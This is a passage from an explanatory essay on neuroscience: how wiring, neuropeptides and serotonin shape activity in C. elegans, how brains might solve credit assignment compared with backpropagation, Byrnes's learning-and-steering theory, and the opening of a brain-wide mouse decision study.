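Randi, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans*, directly measured how activating one neuron affects others in the worm's head. They engineered worms whose neurons respond to a focused beam of light and glow more brightly when active. Every 30 seconds they switched on one neuron for up to half a second and recorded the others. Across 113 worms they measured 23,433 pairs of neurons, or 66 per cent of all the pairs in the head. Only 1,310 of these, about 6 per cent, passed their strict test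 for a reliable response. In many other pairs, the second neuron responded only some of the time.

To predict responses from the wiring, the researchers simulated the whole network, including indirect routes. They used the number of synapses to set the strength of each connection and gene activity to set its sign. Pairs of neurons with a large predicted response tended to have a larger real one, but the overall fit was poor. R² was below zero, which means the predictions were less accurate than always giving the average response. Many neurons joined by a synapse showed no response to each other, while some with almost no predicted connection responded strongly.

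Wrong guesses about strength and sign explained part of the failure. Randi and colleagues optimised the strengths and signs of the simulation's existing connections, which improved the fit but left it poor. They then tested mutant worms that can't properly release the packets containing neuropeptides, small protein-like molecules that drift to cells well beyond the synapse. The wiring predicted these worms' responses somewhat better, though still poorly, which would be expected if neuropeptides had carried some of the missing signals.

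A neuron called RID is the clearest example. In normal worms, activating it produced strong responses in three types of neuron with no direct connection to it. The shortest routes through the wiring took two or three steps and relied on single contacts that appear in only one of four mapped worms. In the mutants, the responses shrank or vanished. All three types also have receptors for neuropeptides that RID makes.

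Randi and colleagues then searched for other pairs that responded reliably in normal worms but reliably failed to respond in the mutants. They found 53, about 4 per cent of the 1,310 responsive pairs. This is probably an underestimate, because the search would miss pairs that also communicate through synapses. Some of these chemical signals were as fast as those between wired neurons.

The engineered worms moved at about a fifth of normal speed or less, even before the researchers held them still. Some of the connections that were silent in these worms might work in a worm that is active, hungry or looking for a mate.

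### What the wiring still explains

Andrew Leifer, whose laboratory made these measurements, still thinks the wiring matters. He told The Transmitter, a neuroscience magazine, that "most signaling is happening along the wires". His group later built a model with connections only where synapses exist and fitted it to the recordings, as described in *Bridging the gap between the connectome and whole-brain activity in C. elegans*. Such a model can predict activity from the wiring, but only after the connection strengths have been estimated from measured activity.

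Likewise, someone with a diagram of the connections in an artificial network such as a language model, but without the weights, could tell very little about what the network does. The number of synapses between two worm neurons is a poor substitute for a weight.

The signalling network is also organised differently from the wiring. Dvali, Seguin and colleagues (2024) compared the two in *Diverging network architecture of the C. elegans connectome and signaling network*. The neurons of the pharynx, the muscular tube the worm feeds with, form a distinct community in both networks, but most other features of the wiring network are missing from the signalling network. Looking for a control centre by finding the best-connected neurons could therefore give different answers in the two networks.

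The wiring has no single point where all pathways meet. Emmons (2024), in *Comprehensive analysis of the C. elegans connectome reveals novel circuits*, found that they converge throughout the network. But *Synchronization properties in C. elegans* cites an experiment in which inhibiting several highly connected neurons disrupted synchronized activity across the brain. Like the super weights in language models, these neurons are important, but that does not make them controllers.

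The problem extends beyond worms. Mice have many silent synapses, which are physically present but transmit nothing, and some cells in the fruit fly's visual system do not respond as expected from their wiring. Neuropeptides may matter less for fast signalling in a large brain, because they would take too long to diffuse across it.

### Two maps of chemical signalling

Biologists have also mapped the worm's chemical signals. These maps link two neurons if one makes a chemical and the other has a receptor for it. A link means only that a signal could pass between them, since the maps don't show when a neuron releases the chemical or how much reaches the other cell.

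Monoamines, the family of chemicals that includes serotonin and dopamine, form a star-shaped signalling network in which a few neurons signal to many. Bentley, Branicky and colleagues (2016), in *The Multilayer Connectome of Caenorhabditis elegans*, found that 18 of the worm's 302 neurons release a monoamine, while as many as 251 have a receptor for one. About 96 per cent of the monoamine links join neurons with no synapse between them. For example, only two neurons release tyramine, and of the 114 neurons with receptors for it, just seven receive a synapse from either.

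The neuropeptide network is much denser than the synaptic one. Ripoll-Sánchez, Watteyne and colleagues (2023), in *The neuropeptidergic connectome of C. elegans*, found that about 34 per cent of all possible links exist, even on cautious assumptions about how far the molecules drift. That is about 31,000 of the 90,902 possible one-way links between the worm's 302 neurons, whereas the synaptic network has roughly 2,300 links. Only 5 per cent of the neuropeptide links run between neurons that also share a synapse. The neuropeptide network's tightly connected core contains 156 neurons, more than half the nervous system, compared with 11 in the synaptic network's core. This led Ripoll-Sánchez and colleagues to call the neuropeptide network decentralised.

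So the same animal has one chemical network with a few broadcasters and another in which about half the neurons are hubs. Most of the neurons at the centre of the first network are sensory or motor neurons, not cells that gather information from the whole brain, although its star shape makes it the obvious place to look for central control. A centre like this is roughly what one would expect if a cell that detects food signalled to every other cell.

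### How serotonin holds a worm in one state

On a lawn of the bacteria it eats, the worm switches abruptly between two states, roaming and dwelling. When roaming, it moves fast and rarely turns, while when dwelling it moves slowly, turns often and stays in a small area to feed. The worm makes the same movements in both states (forward, backward and turning), but in different proportions.

Flavell, Pokala and colleagues (2013) found that in worms, serotonin promotes dwelling and a neuropeptide called PDF promotes roaming (*Serotonin and the Neuropeptide PDF Initiate and Extend Opposing Behavioral States*). Dwelling periods lasted about eight minutes on average, and their lengths followed an exponential distribution, so a dwelling worm has about a 0.2 per cent chance of stopping in any given second, however long it has already dwelt. In mutants without a serotonin receptor called MOD-1, more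 than two-thirds of dwelling periods belonged to a class that lasted only about a minute.

Chemicals can disperse in much less than eight minutes, so something has to keep the state going. In *A neural circuit for flexible control of persistent behavioral states*, Ji, Madan and colleagues (2021) traced this persistence to two groups of neurons that inhibit each other. One is a pair called NSM, which releases serotonin, and the other is a set of neurons that respond to serotonin or PDF and are active during roaming.

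A pair of threshold units shows how this works. Each receives a constant input of 1, and they are connected with weights of −2 in both directions. If the first is on and the second off, the first has a net input of 1 and stays on, while the second has 1 − 2 = −1 and stays off. The reverse arrangement is equally stable. A brief extra input of 1.5 to the second unit turns it on, which turns the first one off, and the new state persists after the extra input ends. The pair therefore stores its current state without a central controller.

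Ji and colleagues recorded ten types of neuron, including NSM, in freely moving worms. NSM became active on average 23 seconds before dwelling began. Stimulating it with light suppressed the roaming neurons and slowed the worm. In mutants that couldn't make serotonin, NSM's bursts of activity were much shorter, presumably because the roaming neurons were no longer inhibited and so shut NSM off. In mutants without the PDF receptor, NSM and a roaming neuron were often active together, and the worms frequently moved at speeds between the normal ranges for roaming and dwelling.

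This nearly meets the standard of evidence for showing that a part chooses among behaviours. NSM's activity predicts the change, stimulating NSM causes it, and removing NSM's chemical upsets the balance between the states while leaving the worm able to do both. But the removal experiments are as much evidence for the role of the loop as for that of NSM. The roaming neurons help determine how long NSM stays active, so the choice between the states depends on both.

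Outside information enters the loop through other neurons. One of them, AIA, processes signals about food odours. Ji and colleagues found that the effect of activating AIA depended on the state the worm was already in. Roaming worms slowed within seconds, while dwelling worms gradually sped up.

### Whether a broadcast chemical is central control

Serotonin's targets respond to it in different ways, so it does not act as a command. The worm *C. elegans* has six known serotonin receptors. Dag, Nwabudike and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting the Functional Organization of the C. elegans Serotonergic System*, tested all 64 combinations of these receptors being present or absent. Three of the receptors could slow the worm by themselves. The other three mostly altered this slowing effect, and one of those three tended to oppose it.

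They also swapped the locations of two serotonin receptors. One normally produces brief slowing and the other sustained slowing, but after the swap each produced the effect typical of its new location. The duration of slowing depended more on which neurons received the serotonin than on which receptor they used to detect it.

A simple equation shows how one chemical can have such varied effects:

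activation = f((1 + r·m) × net)

Here m is the concentration of the chemical, the same for every neuron, and r is a particular neuron's sensitivity to it. Suppose a feeding neuron and a movement neuron both have a net input of 2, and f leaves positive numbers unchanged. With no chemical, both have an activation of 2. If m rises to 1, and r is 0.5 for the feeding neuron and −1 for the movement neuron, their activations become 3 and 0. The network now behaves differently, although none of its weights has changed. *Dynamic functional connectivity in the static connectome of Caenorhabditis elegans* (Flavell and Gordus, 2022) describes the real worm similarly, as fixed wiring whose effective connections change with the chemicals present.

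When Dag and colleagues recorded activity across the brains of worms that were eating, about 45 per cent of neurons followed either NSM's activity or its rate of change. As NSM became more active, neurons for movement tended to become less active and those for feeding more active. These correlations don't show that NSM caused the changes. Some of the neurons have no serotonin receptors, so they may have picked up the pattern from their neighbours.

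But NSM has little control over what the worm does from moment to moment. In the recordings by Ji and colleagues, its activity was unrelated to whether the worm was moving forward or backward and, during roaming, to the worm's speed. Other neurons determine when a dwelling worm backs up or turns. Serotonin changes how often and how fast it does so, much as temperature in a Boltzmann machine changes how freely the units switch without determining which of them do.

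Serotonin gives the worm limited central control. A few neurons influence the state of most of the brain, and their activity reflects both food and feedback from other neurons. But their activity sets broad states rather than specific acts, and their serotonin signal carries little information beyond its amount. The effect of serotonin can also vary with its source. *Deciphering the regulatory mechanism of neural behavioral decisions*, a review, reports that serotonin from NSM promotes dwelling while serotonin from a different pair of neurons, ADF, promotes roaming. Flavell and colleagues had found that worms explored just as much when ADF could not make serotonin, so ADF's role may depend on the conditions.

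Most of this organisation is built in. The wiring is similar from worm to worm, and genes largely determine which neurons carry which receptors. But hunger changes how the system responds. When Dag and colleagues stimulated NSM, worms that had gone without food for three hours slowed down for longer. Worms with only one particular serotonin receptor left showed no such change, which suggests that hunger altered how certain neurons responded to serotonin rather than how much NSM released.

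### Possible counterparts in artificial networks

A close artificial counterpart would have to reach most of the network, affect different parts differently, last much longer than a single step and come from the network itself. Several features of today's language models meet some of these conditions.

A language model's system prompt, the instructions a developer places before the user's text, resembles a chemical signal in some ways. It can affect every later answer, and different attention heads can respond to it differently. But the model doesn't produce it, and it reaches the units by the same route as any other text. It also contains far more detail than the concentration of a chemical. A system prompt can include instructions to answer in French, avoid legal advice and end with a question, whereas serotonin can't specify that a worm should turn left at the edge of the food.

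Text that the model writes for itself is a better match for chemical signals in that it persists and allows feedback. If the model writes "I should check each step" near the start of an answer, that sentence stays in its input and can affect everything that follows, and the model can later write something that overrides it. But the sentence is still a message with specific content and doesn't change how the units respond to all their inputs.

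Gating signals do change how units respond. Kimi K3, for example, uses its own activations to select experts, which changes which units take part. But it selects again for each token at each layer that contains experts. The design has no mechanism for keeping one selection over the next thousand tokens, as the worm's loop keeps a state for minutes.

A language model's sampling temperature can stay the same for a whole conversation, but it acts only on the final scores, and a program outside the network sets it. A steering vector is more like serotonin. Researchers can add the same vector to the residual stream at every token, and each later layer will respond according to its own weights, much as each neuron responds to serotonin according to its receptors. But steering lacks the worm's feedback, since researchers decide how much of the vector to add, whereas the neurons that serotonin suppresses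 can, when active, shut off the neuron that releases it.

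## How a network or a brain tells each neuron what to change

When a few of a worm's neurons release serotonin, they change how neurons across much of its brain respond, but the effect fades within minutes. Learning needs lasting and far more specific changes, mostly in the strengths of synapses. When a tennis player hits the ball into the net, millions of neurons are involved, but only some of their synapses contribute to the mistake. The credit assignment problem is working out which connections to change, in which direction and by how much.

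To learn, a network or a brain has to get information about its results to the connections that produced them. If all of that information comes from one source, learning is centrally controlled.

### Credit assignment with two weights

The smallest network that has the problem is a chain of an input, one hidden unit and an output. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose each unit passes on its net input unchanged. The input is 1, the weights are w₁ = 0.5 and w₂ = 0.8, and the output should be 1.

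hidden activation = 1 × 0.5 = 0.5

output = 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4

error = 1 − 0.4 = 0.6

The second weight is easy to correct, because the error appears right where that weight ends. The first weight is harder, since it affects the output only through w₂. Backpropagation therefore multiplies the error by w₂ on the way back:

signal to the hidden unit = 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48

Each weight then changes by the product of a small learning rate, the weight's input and the signal at its receiving end. With a learning rate of 0.1, w₁ rises by 0.1 × 1 × 0.48 = 0.048 and w₂ by 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.03, which lifts the output from 0.4 to about 0.455. If w₂ had been −0.8, the signal at the hidden neuron would have been negative and w₁ would have correctly fallen, because a lower hidden activation would then raise the output.

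In a larger network, a hidden unit has many outgoing weights. Backpropagation multiplies each weight by the error at the unit it leads to, then adds up the results. Every hidden unit therefore gets its own signal, which can differ in size and sign from its neighbour's.

### Why a brain cannot easily do this

Francis Crick argued in 1989 that backpropagation was unrealistic as a description of the brain. The objection that has worried people most concerns w₂, which was 0.8 in the calculation above. In a brain, w₂ would be the strength of a synapse at the far end of the hidden neuron's axon, and spikes normally travel along an axon only outward. The error would have to return by a different route, through a synapse of exactly the same strength, and that synapse would have to change whenever w₂ did. Stephen Grossberg, an early modeller of neural networks, named this the weight transport problem.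 Some chemicals do travel back along axons, but Lillicrap, Cownden and colleagues point out in *Random synaptic feedback weights support error backpropagation for deep learning* (2016) that these chemicals move far too slowly to carry the error. Many brain areas connect in both directions, but nobody has found connections that match so precisely.

Backpropagation also needs separate phases. The training program runs the network forwards, stores the activations, and then sends the errors backwards. A brain keeps receiving new input, and if errors arrived as ordinary signals, they would alter the activity that the calculation depends on.

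Errors can also be negative, and a neuron can't fire a negative number of spikes. It could signal a negative error by firing less than usual, but a neuron that normally fires five times a second has little room to do so, because its rate can rise to 50 but can't fall below zero.

O'Reilly (2026) argues in *This is how the Neocortex Learns* that these objections led many scientists to believe mistakenly that backpropagation and biology are fundamentally incompatible. Brains probably don't run the textbook algorithm, but several schemes produce similar signals with less demanding mechanisms.

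### Random feedback

Lillicrap, Cownden and colleagues showed that the feedback connections don't have to copy the forward ones. In their method, feedback alignment, the error returns through fixed random weights. In the two-weight chain, a fixed random number b replaces w₂ on the way back, and the update rule for w₂ stays the same.

If b is 0.3, the signal to the hidden unit is 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.18. This is too small but has the right sign, so w₁ rises by 0.018 on the first step. Learning is slower, but the output still reaches 1, with w₁ at about 0.75 and w₂ at about 1.33.

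With a feedback weight of −0.3, the network still learns, but its output gets worse at first. The signal is now −0.18, so w₁ falls when it ought to rise. It keeps falling as long as the output is too low, and at a learning rate of 0.1 it becomes negative on the 24th step, which makes the hidden activation negative too. Since the change in w₂ is the learning rate times the hidden activation times the error, w₂ then starts to fall, and it becomes negative on the 47th step. From then on the feedback has the right sign, because lowering the hidden activation raises the output. The weights end up near −1.1 and −0.9, and their product is about 1. The forward weight w₂ now has the same sign as the feedback weight, although the learning procedure never compared them.

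In larger networks, Lillicrap and colleagues measured the angle between the random signal and the signal backpropagation would have sent. It began at about 90 degrees, where the random signal neither helps nor hurts on average, and soon shrank, though not to zero. On a standard test of handwritten digits, feedback alignment had an error rate of 2.1 per cent and backpropagation 2.4 per cent. When the researchers deleted half of the forward and feedback connections at random, feedback alignment had an error rate of 2.4 per cent.

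The method works less well in deep networks. *Deep Learning With Asymmetric Connections and Hebbian Updates* describes this decline and a fix that rescales each layer's outputs, which recovers most of the loss in some designs. In 2018 Sergey Bartunov and colleagues found that feedback alignment did much worse than backpropagation at sorting photographs into 1,000 categories. So random feedback removes the need for exact copies of the weights, but it probably isn't enough to explain how a brain with many stages learns. The basic version also assumes that the error reaches each neuron through its own channel, which affects only learning, so the problems of phases and signs remain largely unsolved.

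### Learning from a change in activity

Another way round those problems is to have no separate error signal. In 2020 Lillicrap, Santoro and colleagues, in *Backpropagation and the brain*, proposed that feedback connections change the activity of neurons, and that synapses learn from the differences. A version of the idea was already part of the Boltzmann machine, which learned by comparing its activity in two phases. Jang, Flores and colleagues (2026), in *Synaptic Plasticity as a Function of the Temporal Derivative*, give the rule as

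change in weight = x⁺y⁺ − x⁻y⁻

where x is the activity of the sending neuron and y that of the receiving one. The minus signs mark activity while the brain is predicting something, and the plus signs mark activity just after the outcome arrives. Suppose x is 1 throughout. If feedback about the outcome raises y from 0.5 to 0.6, the weight rises by 0.1. If it lowers y to 0.4, the weight falls by 0.1. Every activity is positive, yet the difference has a sign, and a synapse needs only the activity of the two neurons it joins.

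Jang and colleagues tested whether real synapses behave this way. They stimulated the inputs to single neurons in slices of mouse hippocampus, a region important for memory. Each pattern of stimulation lasted 200 milliseconds and was repeated ten times. In each half of the pattern, they used either 25 or 50 pulses a second, with a matching weak or strong current into the receiving neuron. Half an hour later, the response to a test pulse was 42 per cent above its starting level if activity had risen from low to high, and 27 per cent below it if activity had fallen from high to low. Steady activity produced no reliable change at either level.

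The steady high condition is the most informative because it involved the most joint activity, so on the traditional view, often summed up as "neurons that fire together wire together", it should have strengthened the synapses most. Instead, synapses strengthened when activity rose and weakened when it fell. But the experimenters produced the rise and fall in activity, so the result doesn't show that activity in a living brain rises and falls in step with errors. The result also comes from the hippocampus of very young mice, while the theory is mainly about the neocortex, the layered sheet that makes up most of the human cortex.

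O'Reilly proposes that the two phases come from the pulvinar, a part of the thalamus deep in the brain. It receives many weak inputs from higher areas of the cortex and a few very strong ones from lower areas. The strong inputs arrive in bursts every 100 to 200 milliseconds. Between bursts, the pulvinar would reflect what the higher areas predict, and during a burst it would reflect what happened. It sends both back to the cortex, one after the other. If this is right, the cortex needs no program to start and stop the phases, and the correct answers come from what happens in the world.

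In *Inferring neural activity before plasticity as a foundation for learning beyond backpropagation* (2024), Song, Millidge and colleagues think the search for approximations to backpropagation is a mistake. They propose instead prospective configuration, in which the whole network first settles into a pattern of activity that fits the outcome, and the weights then change to make that pattern more likely next time. Their example is a bear that sees a river and expects to hear water and smell salmon. One day it smells the salmon but hears nothing, perhaps because it has hurt its ear.

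Suppose the sight of the river activates a hidden unit, which predicts the sound of the river and the smell of salmon, and all the weights and activations are 1. The error is −1 for the sound and 0 for the smell. With a learning rate of 0.1, backpropagation reduces both weights on the path to the sound to 0.9. On the next visit, the bear's expectation of the sound drops to 0.81. Its expectation of the smell also drops, to 0.9, even though it was correct, because the two paths share the first weight.

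In prospective configuration, the outputs stay fixed at what the bear sensed, and the hidden activation h moves to the value that makes the total mismatch as small as possible:

mismatch = (h − 1)² + (0 − h)² + (1 − h)²

The best value is two-thirds. At that value the smell is higher than the value predicted from the hidden unit, so the weight to the smell increases and partly makes up for the drop elsewhere. After one update the expected sound is 0.92 and the expected smell 0.99. The bear learns less from a single visit than with backpropagation, but the unwanted drop in expected smell is about 16 per cent as large as the drop in expected sound, compared with 53 per cent for backpropagation.

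In simulations, Song and colleagues found that a 15-layer network learned to classify images faster this way. The simulations also matched several experimental results in people and rats that backpropagation didn't explain. The comparison favours conditions that animals face, such as learning from one experience at a time, whereas engineers usually average over many examples before changing weights. The two accounts are similar in that feedback changes activity before synapses change. The learning comes close to backpropagation when the change in activity is very small, but not when the network settles fully. Synapses like those in Jang's slices might support learning under either account.

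### Dopamine as a single signal for many neurons

All of these schemes give different neurons different signals. The best-known teaching signal in the brain seems to work in a cruder way. In the 1990s Wolfram Schultz recorded neurons that release dopamine in monkeys, and with Peter Dayan and Read Montague he showed that their firing matched a quantity from the theory of learning by reward:

reward error = reward + value expected now − value expected a moment ago

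Suppose a monkey has learned that a light means juice worth 1. When the light comes on unexpectedly, the expected value jumps from 0 to 1, so the reward error is 1 and the dopamine neurons fire a burst. When the juice arrives, the reward matches the expected value, so the error is 0 and the neurons barely respond. If the juice fails to come, the error is −1 and the neurons briefly stop firing. A connection that was recently active can become stronger after a burst and weaker after a pause.

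Sending the same reward signal to every neuron works, but it is slow, because a neuron can't tell from the signal whether its own activity helped. Suppose ten neurons contribute equally and independently to a result. The correlation between any one neuron's activity and the result is 1/√10, or 0.32, so a moderate number of trials would be enough to identify the useful neurons. With a million neurons the correlation is 0.001, and about 100,000 times as many trials are needed. In a test by Lillicrap, Cownden and colleagues on a small network, a method that sent the same reward to every unit learned much more slowly than backpropagation or feedback alignment.

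Later recordings showed that dopamine neurons vary more than the early work suggested. Some respond to movement, and different neurons respond as if different amounts of reward were predicted. But their axons branch so widely that dopamine is still unlikely to be the signal that makes one cortical neuron fire more and the neuron next to it fire less.

### A test in mice

To find out whether the cortex has more specific signals, a researcher needs to know which way each neuron should change, and in ordinary learning nobody knows this. Valerio Francioni, Mark Harnett and others at MIT solved the problem by choosing the direction themselves. Their study appeared in *Nature* in February 2026, and an earlier version, *Vectorized instructive signals in cortical dendrites during a brain-computer interface task* (Francioni, Tang and colleagues, 2025), gives the details.

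The researchers chose eight or ten neurons in the retrosplenial cortex of each of six mice and divided them at random into two groups of four or five. A computer compared the average activity of the groups and used the difference to rotate a striped pattern on a screen. Activity in one group, P+, turned the stripes towards horizontal, and activity in the other, P−, turned them back towards vertical. If the stripes reached horizontal within 28 seconds, the mouse got a drop of sugar water. The researchers set the difficulty so that a mouse would succeed half the time by chance. Accuracy averaged 63 per cent over the first eight days and 80 per cent over the next six. The mice improved mainly by reducing the activity of the P− neurons, while the P+ neurons stayed about as active as before.

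These were large neurons whose main dendrite rises towards the surface of the brain and branches there. Inputs from earlier stages arrive mostly near the cell body, and feedback arrives mostly at the far branches, so many theorists had suspected that teaching signals arrive there too. The team used a fluorescent protein that brightens when a neuron is active to record each neuron both near the cell body and far up the dendrite.

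The two signals nearly always rose together, but not in fixed proportion. The researchers fitted a line through all of a neuron's events and measured how far each dendritic signal was above or below it. If a cell-body signal of 10 usually goes with a dendritic signal of 8, a dendritic signal of 9 is 1 above the line. This difference is the part of the dendrite's activity that the cell body's activity doesn't account for.

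A classifier using the differences could distinguish successful from failed trials with 57 per cent accuracy in the two seconds before the result, and rewarded from unrewarded trials with 63 per cent accuracy in the two seconds after it. Both figures are modest but were reliably above chance.

In the main test, the dendrites of the two groups changed in opposite directions as the stripes moved towards or away from the target. P+ dendrites were relatively more active than P− dendrites while the error was shrinking, and relatively less active while it was growing. If one signal went to every neuron, both groups should have changed in the same direction. The opposite changes appeared in all six mice, and they held when Francioni and colleagues looked only at neurons whose cell bodies were equally active in both situations. Neither location nor a previous role can easily explain the result, because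 the neurons were assigned to their groups at random and the groups were mixed together in the same patch of cortex.

The difference was small, about 0.15 standard deviations in each situation. It also appeared in neurons that had no effect on the screen but tended to fire with one of the groups. This suggests the signals may go to sets of neurons that fire together. They would then be less exact than backpropagation, which gives each unit a separate number, but still much more specific than a single signal broadcast to all neurons.

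In a second set of mice, the team used light to activate inhibitory neurons that suppress the far branches of the dendrites. The opposite signals disappeared and the mice didn't learn. Their accuracy was 51 per cent early in training and 56 per cent later, and neither figure was reliably different from chance.

However, the intervention also cut the rate of activity near the cell bodies by almost 80 per cent. The researchers adjusted the task to the lower activity so the mice could still earn rewards by chance, but nearly silent neurons may learn badly for other reasons. The experiment shows that learning needed normal activity in this circuit. It is weaker evidence that the small differences between dendrites acted as the teaching signal, and Francioni and colleagues accept that some of the dendritic activity may reflect the neurons' ordinary processing.

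Even if the signals do drive learning, they don't show that the brain uses backpropagation. The signals tracked whether the error was rising or falling, whereas backpropagation uses the error itself. The team recorded only one area, so the results can't show whether errors pass back from area to area or each area computes its own. They also don't show where the signals come from. The results could also fit target propagation, which gives each neuron a target level of activity instead of an error. The experiment does count against the idea that the cortex learns only from signals that are the same for every neuron. In an account by MIT Brain and Cognitive Sciences, Harnett says that learning from broadcast chemicals "works, but it's inefficient", and the brain may well use both broadcast and neuron-specific signals.

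### How cortical feedback might carry the signals

Several models from 2026 propose a version of the missing circuit. *‘Backpropagation and the brain’ realized in cortical error neuron microcircuits* (Max, Jaras and colleagues, 2026) models each area of the cortex with two populations of neurons. One represents what is happening, the other represents errors, and each sends signals to other areas through its own connections. Both populations send their signals at the same time, so the model learns continuously rather than in separate phases. The model also drops the assumption that each area connects only to the next one in line, and it uses real connection densities from the macaque visual cortex.

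The best evidence for error neurons is that cells in the upper layers of the cortex respond strongly when an animal's expectations are wrong. O'Reilly doubts that the cortex could keep an error pathway separate, given how densely its neurons connect, and he sees no good evidence for the strict separation that models with error neurons need. It would help a lot to settle the question if researchers found neurons that barely respond to a stimulus unless it is unexpected, and traced their outputs to other cells of the same kind.

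*Cell-type-specific cortical feedback coordinates hierarchical credit assignment* (Greedy, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) presents a theory that does not need a separate population of neurons for errors. In this theory, feedback reaches a neuron's dendrites through particular types of cell and changes how often the neuron fires in rapid bursts, and these bursts change its synapses. Inhibitory neurons limit how many independent signals the feedback can carry. This would fit the mouse experiment, where activating inhibitory neurons eliminated the opposite signals, though the theory covers much more than that experiment tested.

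Learning seems to depend more on how specific the feedback is than on how a synapse uses it. In *Shunting Inhibition and Dendritic Branching Shape Local Credit Assignment*, Safaai, Richards and Sabatini (2026) tested simulated neurons with branching dendrites on three image tasks. With restricted feedback, accuracy stayed 5 to 6 percentage points below that of backpropagation. When each neuron received its own feedback, even a simple local rule came close to backpropagation's accuracy.

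A signal specific to each neuron can still come from a central source. *Dendritic structure enables powerful plasticity* (2026) contrasts models in which each area reconstructs its own errors with deep feedback control, a model that computes the mismatch at the network's output in one place and broadcasts it to every area at once. Each neuron can receive that broadcast through its own feedback weights, so the effect differs from neuron to neuron. The recordings therefore can't show whether the opposite signals in the mouse dendrites came from a central source or from local circuits.

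### What directs learning in a network and in a brain

Training an artificial network involves stronger central control than anything in the worm. One program outside the network makes every change to the weights, always to reduce the loss. Developers of language models usually switch losses partway through, first training a model to predict text and later rewarding good answers, but at any given step the program adjusts the weights to reduce a single number.

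That control has two limits. The loss measures results but doesn't specify how the network should produce them, so training can lead to organisation that nobody planned, such as the attention heads that copy earlier text. The training program also stops when training ends, and a finished language model answers questions without using the loss. The connectionists could therefore be right that a network's behaviour has no central controller, even though a central program directed every step of its training.

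Each synapse in a brain changes through its own chemistry, without an outside program. The brain also seems to have several teaching signals. Dopamine signals reward, and the cortex could learn about the world from the difference between what it predicts and what happens. The cerebellum helps to coordinate movement, and in adults each main output neuron of its outer layer receives one especially powerful input fibre that often signals errors in movement. These signals can conflict, as when a drug produces a large reward signal in someone who correctly predicts that taking it will end badly.

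Some of the standards behind these signals are innate. Francioni and colleagues invented the rule that connected ten neurons to a drop of sugar water, but they didn't have to teach the mice to like sugar. Genes had already made sweetness rewarding, much as an engineer chooses a loss function before training starts. The comparison isn't exact, because hunger and thirst change what counts as a reward from hour to hour.

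### Byrnes's learning and steering parts

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher with a background in physics, has built a theory of the whole brain around this division. In a series of essays from 2022, he divides the brain into a learning part and a steering part. The learning part includes the cortex, the hippocampus, the cerebellum and most of the striatum and amygdala, and makes up about 96 per cent of a human brain by volume. Genes set up its broad wiring and its learning rules, but he thinks it starts with no useful knowledge, like a network with random weights. The steering part consists mainly of the hypothalamus and the brainstem. Genes specify most of what it does, including drives such as hunger and reactions such as flinching.

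In this theory, the steering part works a little like a loss function that can change over time. It has some senses of its own, and it sends reward signals and other corrections to the learning part. The learning part also contains predictors that estimate what the steering part will soon need, for example whether food is coming and the mouth should water. The steering part uses those estimates to score the plan the animal is considering, and a bad score makes the learning part drop it and try another.

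Byrnes's favourite example is an experiment that Mike Robinson and Kent Berridge published in 2013. Rats learned that when a lever appeared, a very salty liquid would squirt into their mouths, and they shrank away from the lever. The researchers then used drugs to make the rats severely salt-deprived, a state they had never experienced. When the lever next appeared, the rats rushed to it and nibbled it before tasting the salt again. If they had stored only a single learned value for the lever, they should still have avoided it. On Byrnes's account, a predictor had learned that the lever meant salt, and the steering part scored the same prediction differently because the body now needed salt.

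This is a limited form of central control. A small part of the system, with innate standards, would set the direction of learning and influence which plans survive, but it would work from a handful of scores and have little access to the plans' contents. For example, a person's hypothalamus may help determine how worried they feel about a mortgage, but it doesn't represent what a mortgage is.

The cortex may have more built in at birth than Byrnes allows. In people blind from birth, areas of the visual cortex still respond more to some categories of object than others, in roughly the same places as in sighted people. Byrnes can reasonably answer that genes set the long-range wiring and each area learns its content from the input it receives, but this makes it hard to separate innate wiring from innate knowledge. The steering part is also hard to classify, since circuits in the hypothalamus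 change with experience. Byrnes accepts some learning there and claims only that the steering part doesn't start from nothing.

The theory must also explain how genes can refer to things an animal has to learn about. A circuit can easily respond to sugar on the tongue, but it is much less clear how one could respond to a friend's admiration, because every brain represents friends with different neurons. Byrnes treats this as an open problem and suggests that simple innate cues, such as faces and voices, train predictors that later respond to more abstract situations.

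The influence also runs both ways. The cortex sends many connections to the hypothalamus and to the neurons that release dopamine, and people go on hunger strike despite one of the strongest innate drives. Byrnes would say that another drive, such as the wish for approval, has outweighed hunger. That may be true, but unless the theory specifies the drives and their strengths in advance, it could explain almost any choice after the fact.

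## Where a mouse's brain makes a simple decision

In Byrnes's theory, a few innate circuits help determine which plans an animal pursues. Testing whether any part of a brain makes its choices is hard because neuroscientists have usually recorded from only a few areas they already suspected were involved, and each laboratory has used its own task. The International Brain Laboratory, a collaboration of research groups in Europe and the United States, had many laboratories record from nearly the whole mouse brain during the same task. It published the main results in two papers in September 2025.

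### The wheel task

A mouse sits with its head held still and its front paws on a small wheel. A striped patch, called a grating, appears on the left or right of a screen, and the mouse has to turn the wheel to move the grating to the centre. A correct turn earns a drop of water, and a wrong one brings a burst of noise and a two-second wait. The grating's contrast varies from full to zero. On zero-contrast trials nothing appears, but one side still counts as correct.

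After the first 90 trials, the grating appears on the right with probability 0.8 in some blocks of trials and 0.2 in others. A block lasts between 20 and 100 trials, and the mouse gets no signal when a new one begins.

An ideal observer would combine these odds with what it sees:

odds after looking = odds before looking × strength of the visual evidence

In a block that favours the right, the odds before the mouse looks are 4 to 1 that the grating is on the right. If a faint image is twice as likely when the grating is on the left as when it is on the right, the odds for the right fall to 2 to 1, so the right is still the better choice. If a clear image is a thousand times as likely when the grating is on the left, the odds become 250 to 1 for the left. Expectations should therefore matter most when the grating is faint, and the mice behaved this way.

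The mice chose correctly on 81.4 per cent of all trials and 58.7 per cent of zero-contrast trials. The second figure is close to the 61.1 per cent that an ideal observer would score if it estimated the odds from past trials and chose each side in proportion to them.

### Signals across the whole brain

*A brain-wide map of neural activity during complex behaviour* (Meshulam, Angelaki and colleagues, 2025) describes recordings from 139 mice in 12 laboratories. The researchers inserted 699 probes, which passed through 279 brain areas in total. Software separated the signals into 621,733 units, some of which mixed the spikes of several neurons. Strict quality checks left 75,708 clearly isolated neurons, and the main analyses covered the 201 regions with enough of these neurons.

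Signals about the grating were the least widespread. They appeared after about 34 milliseconds in the part of the thalamus that receives input from the eyes, after 42 in the primary visual cortex, and after 100 to 120 in parts of the midbrain and hindbrain. When Meshulam and colleagues held the other variables constant, only 0.5 per cent of neurons responded differently to left and right gratings in the first 100 milliseconds.

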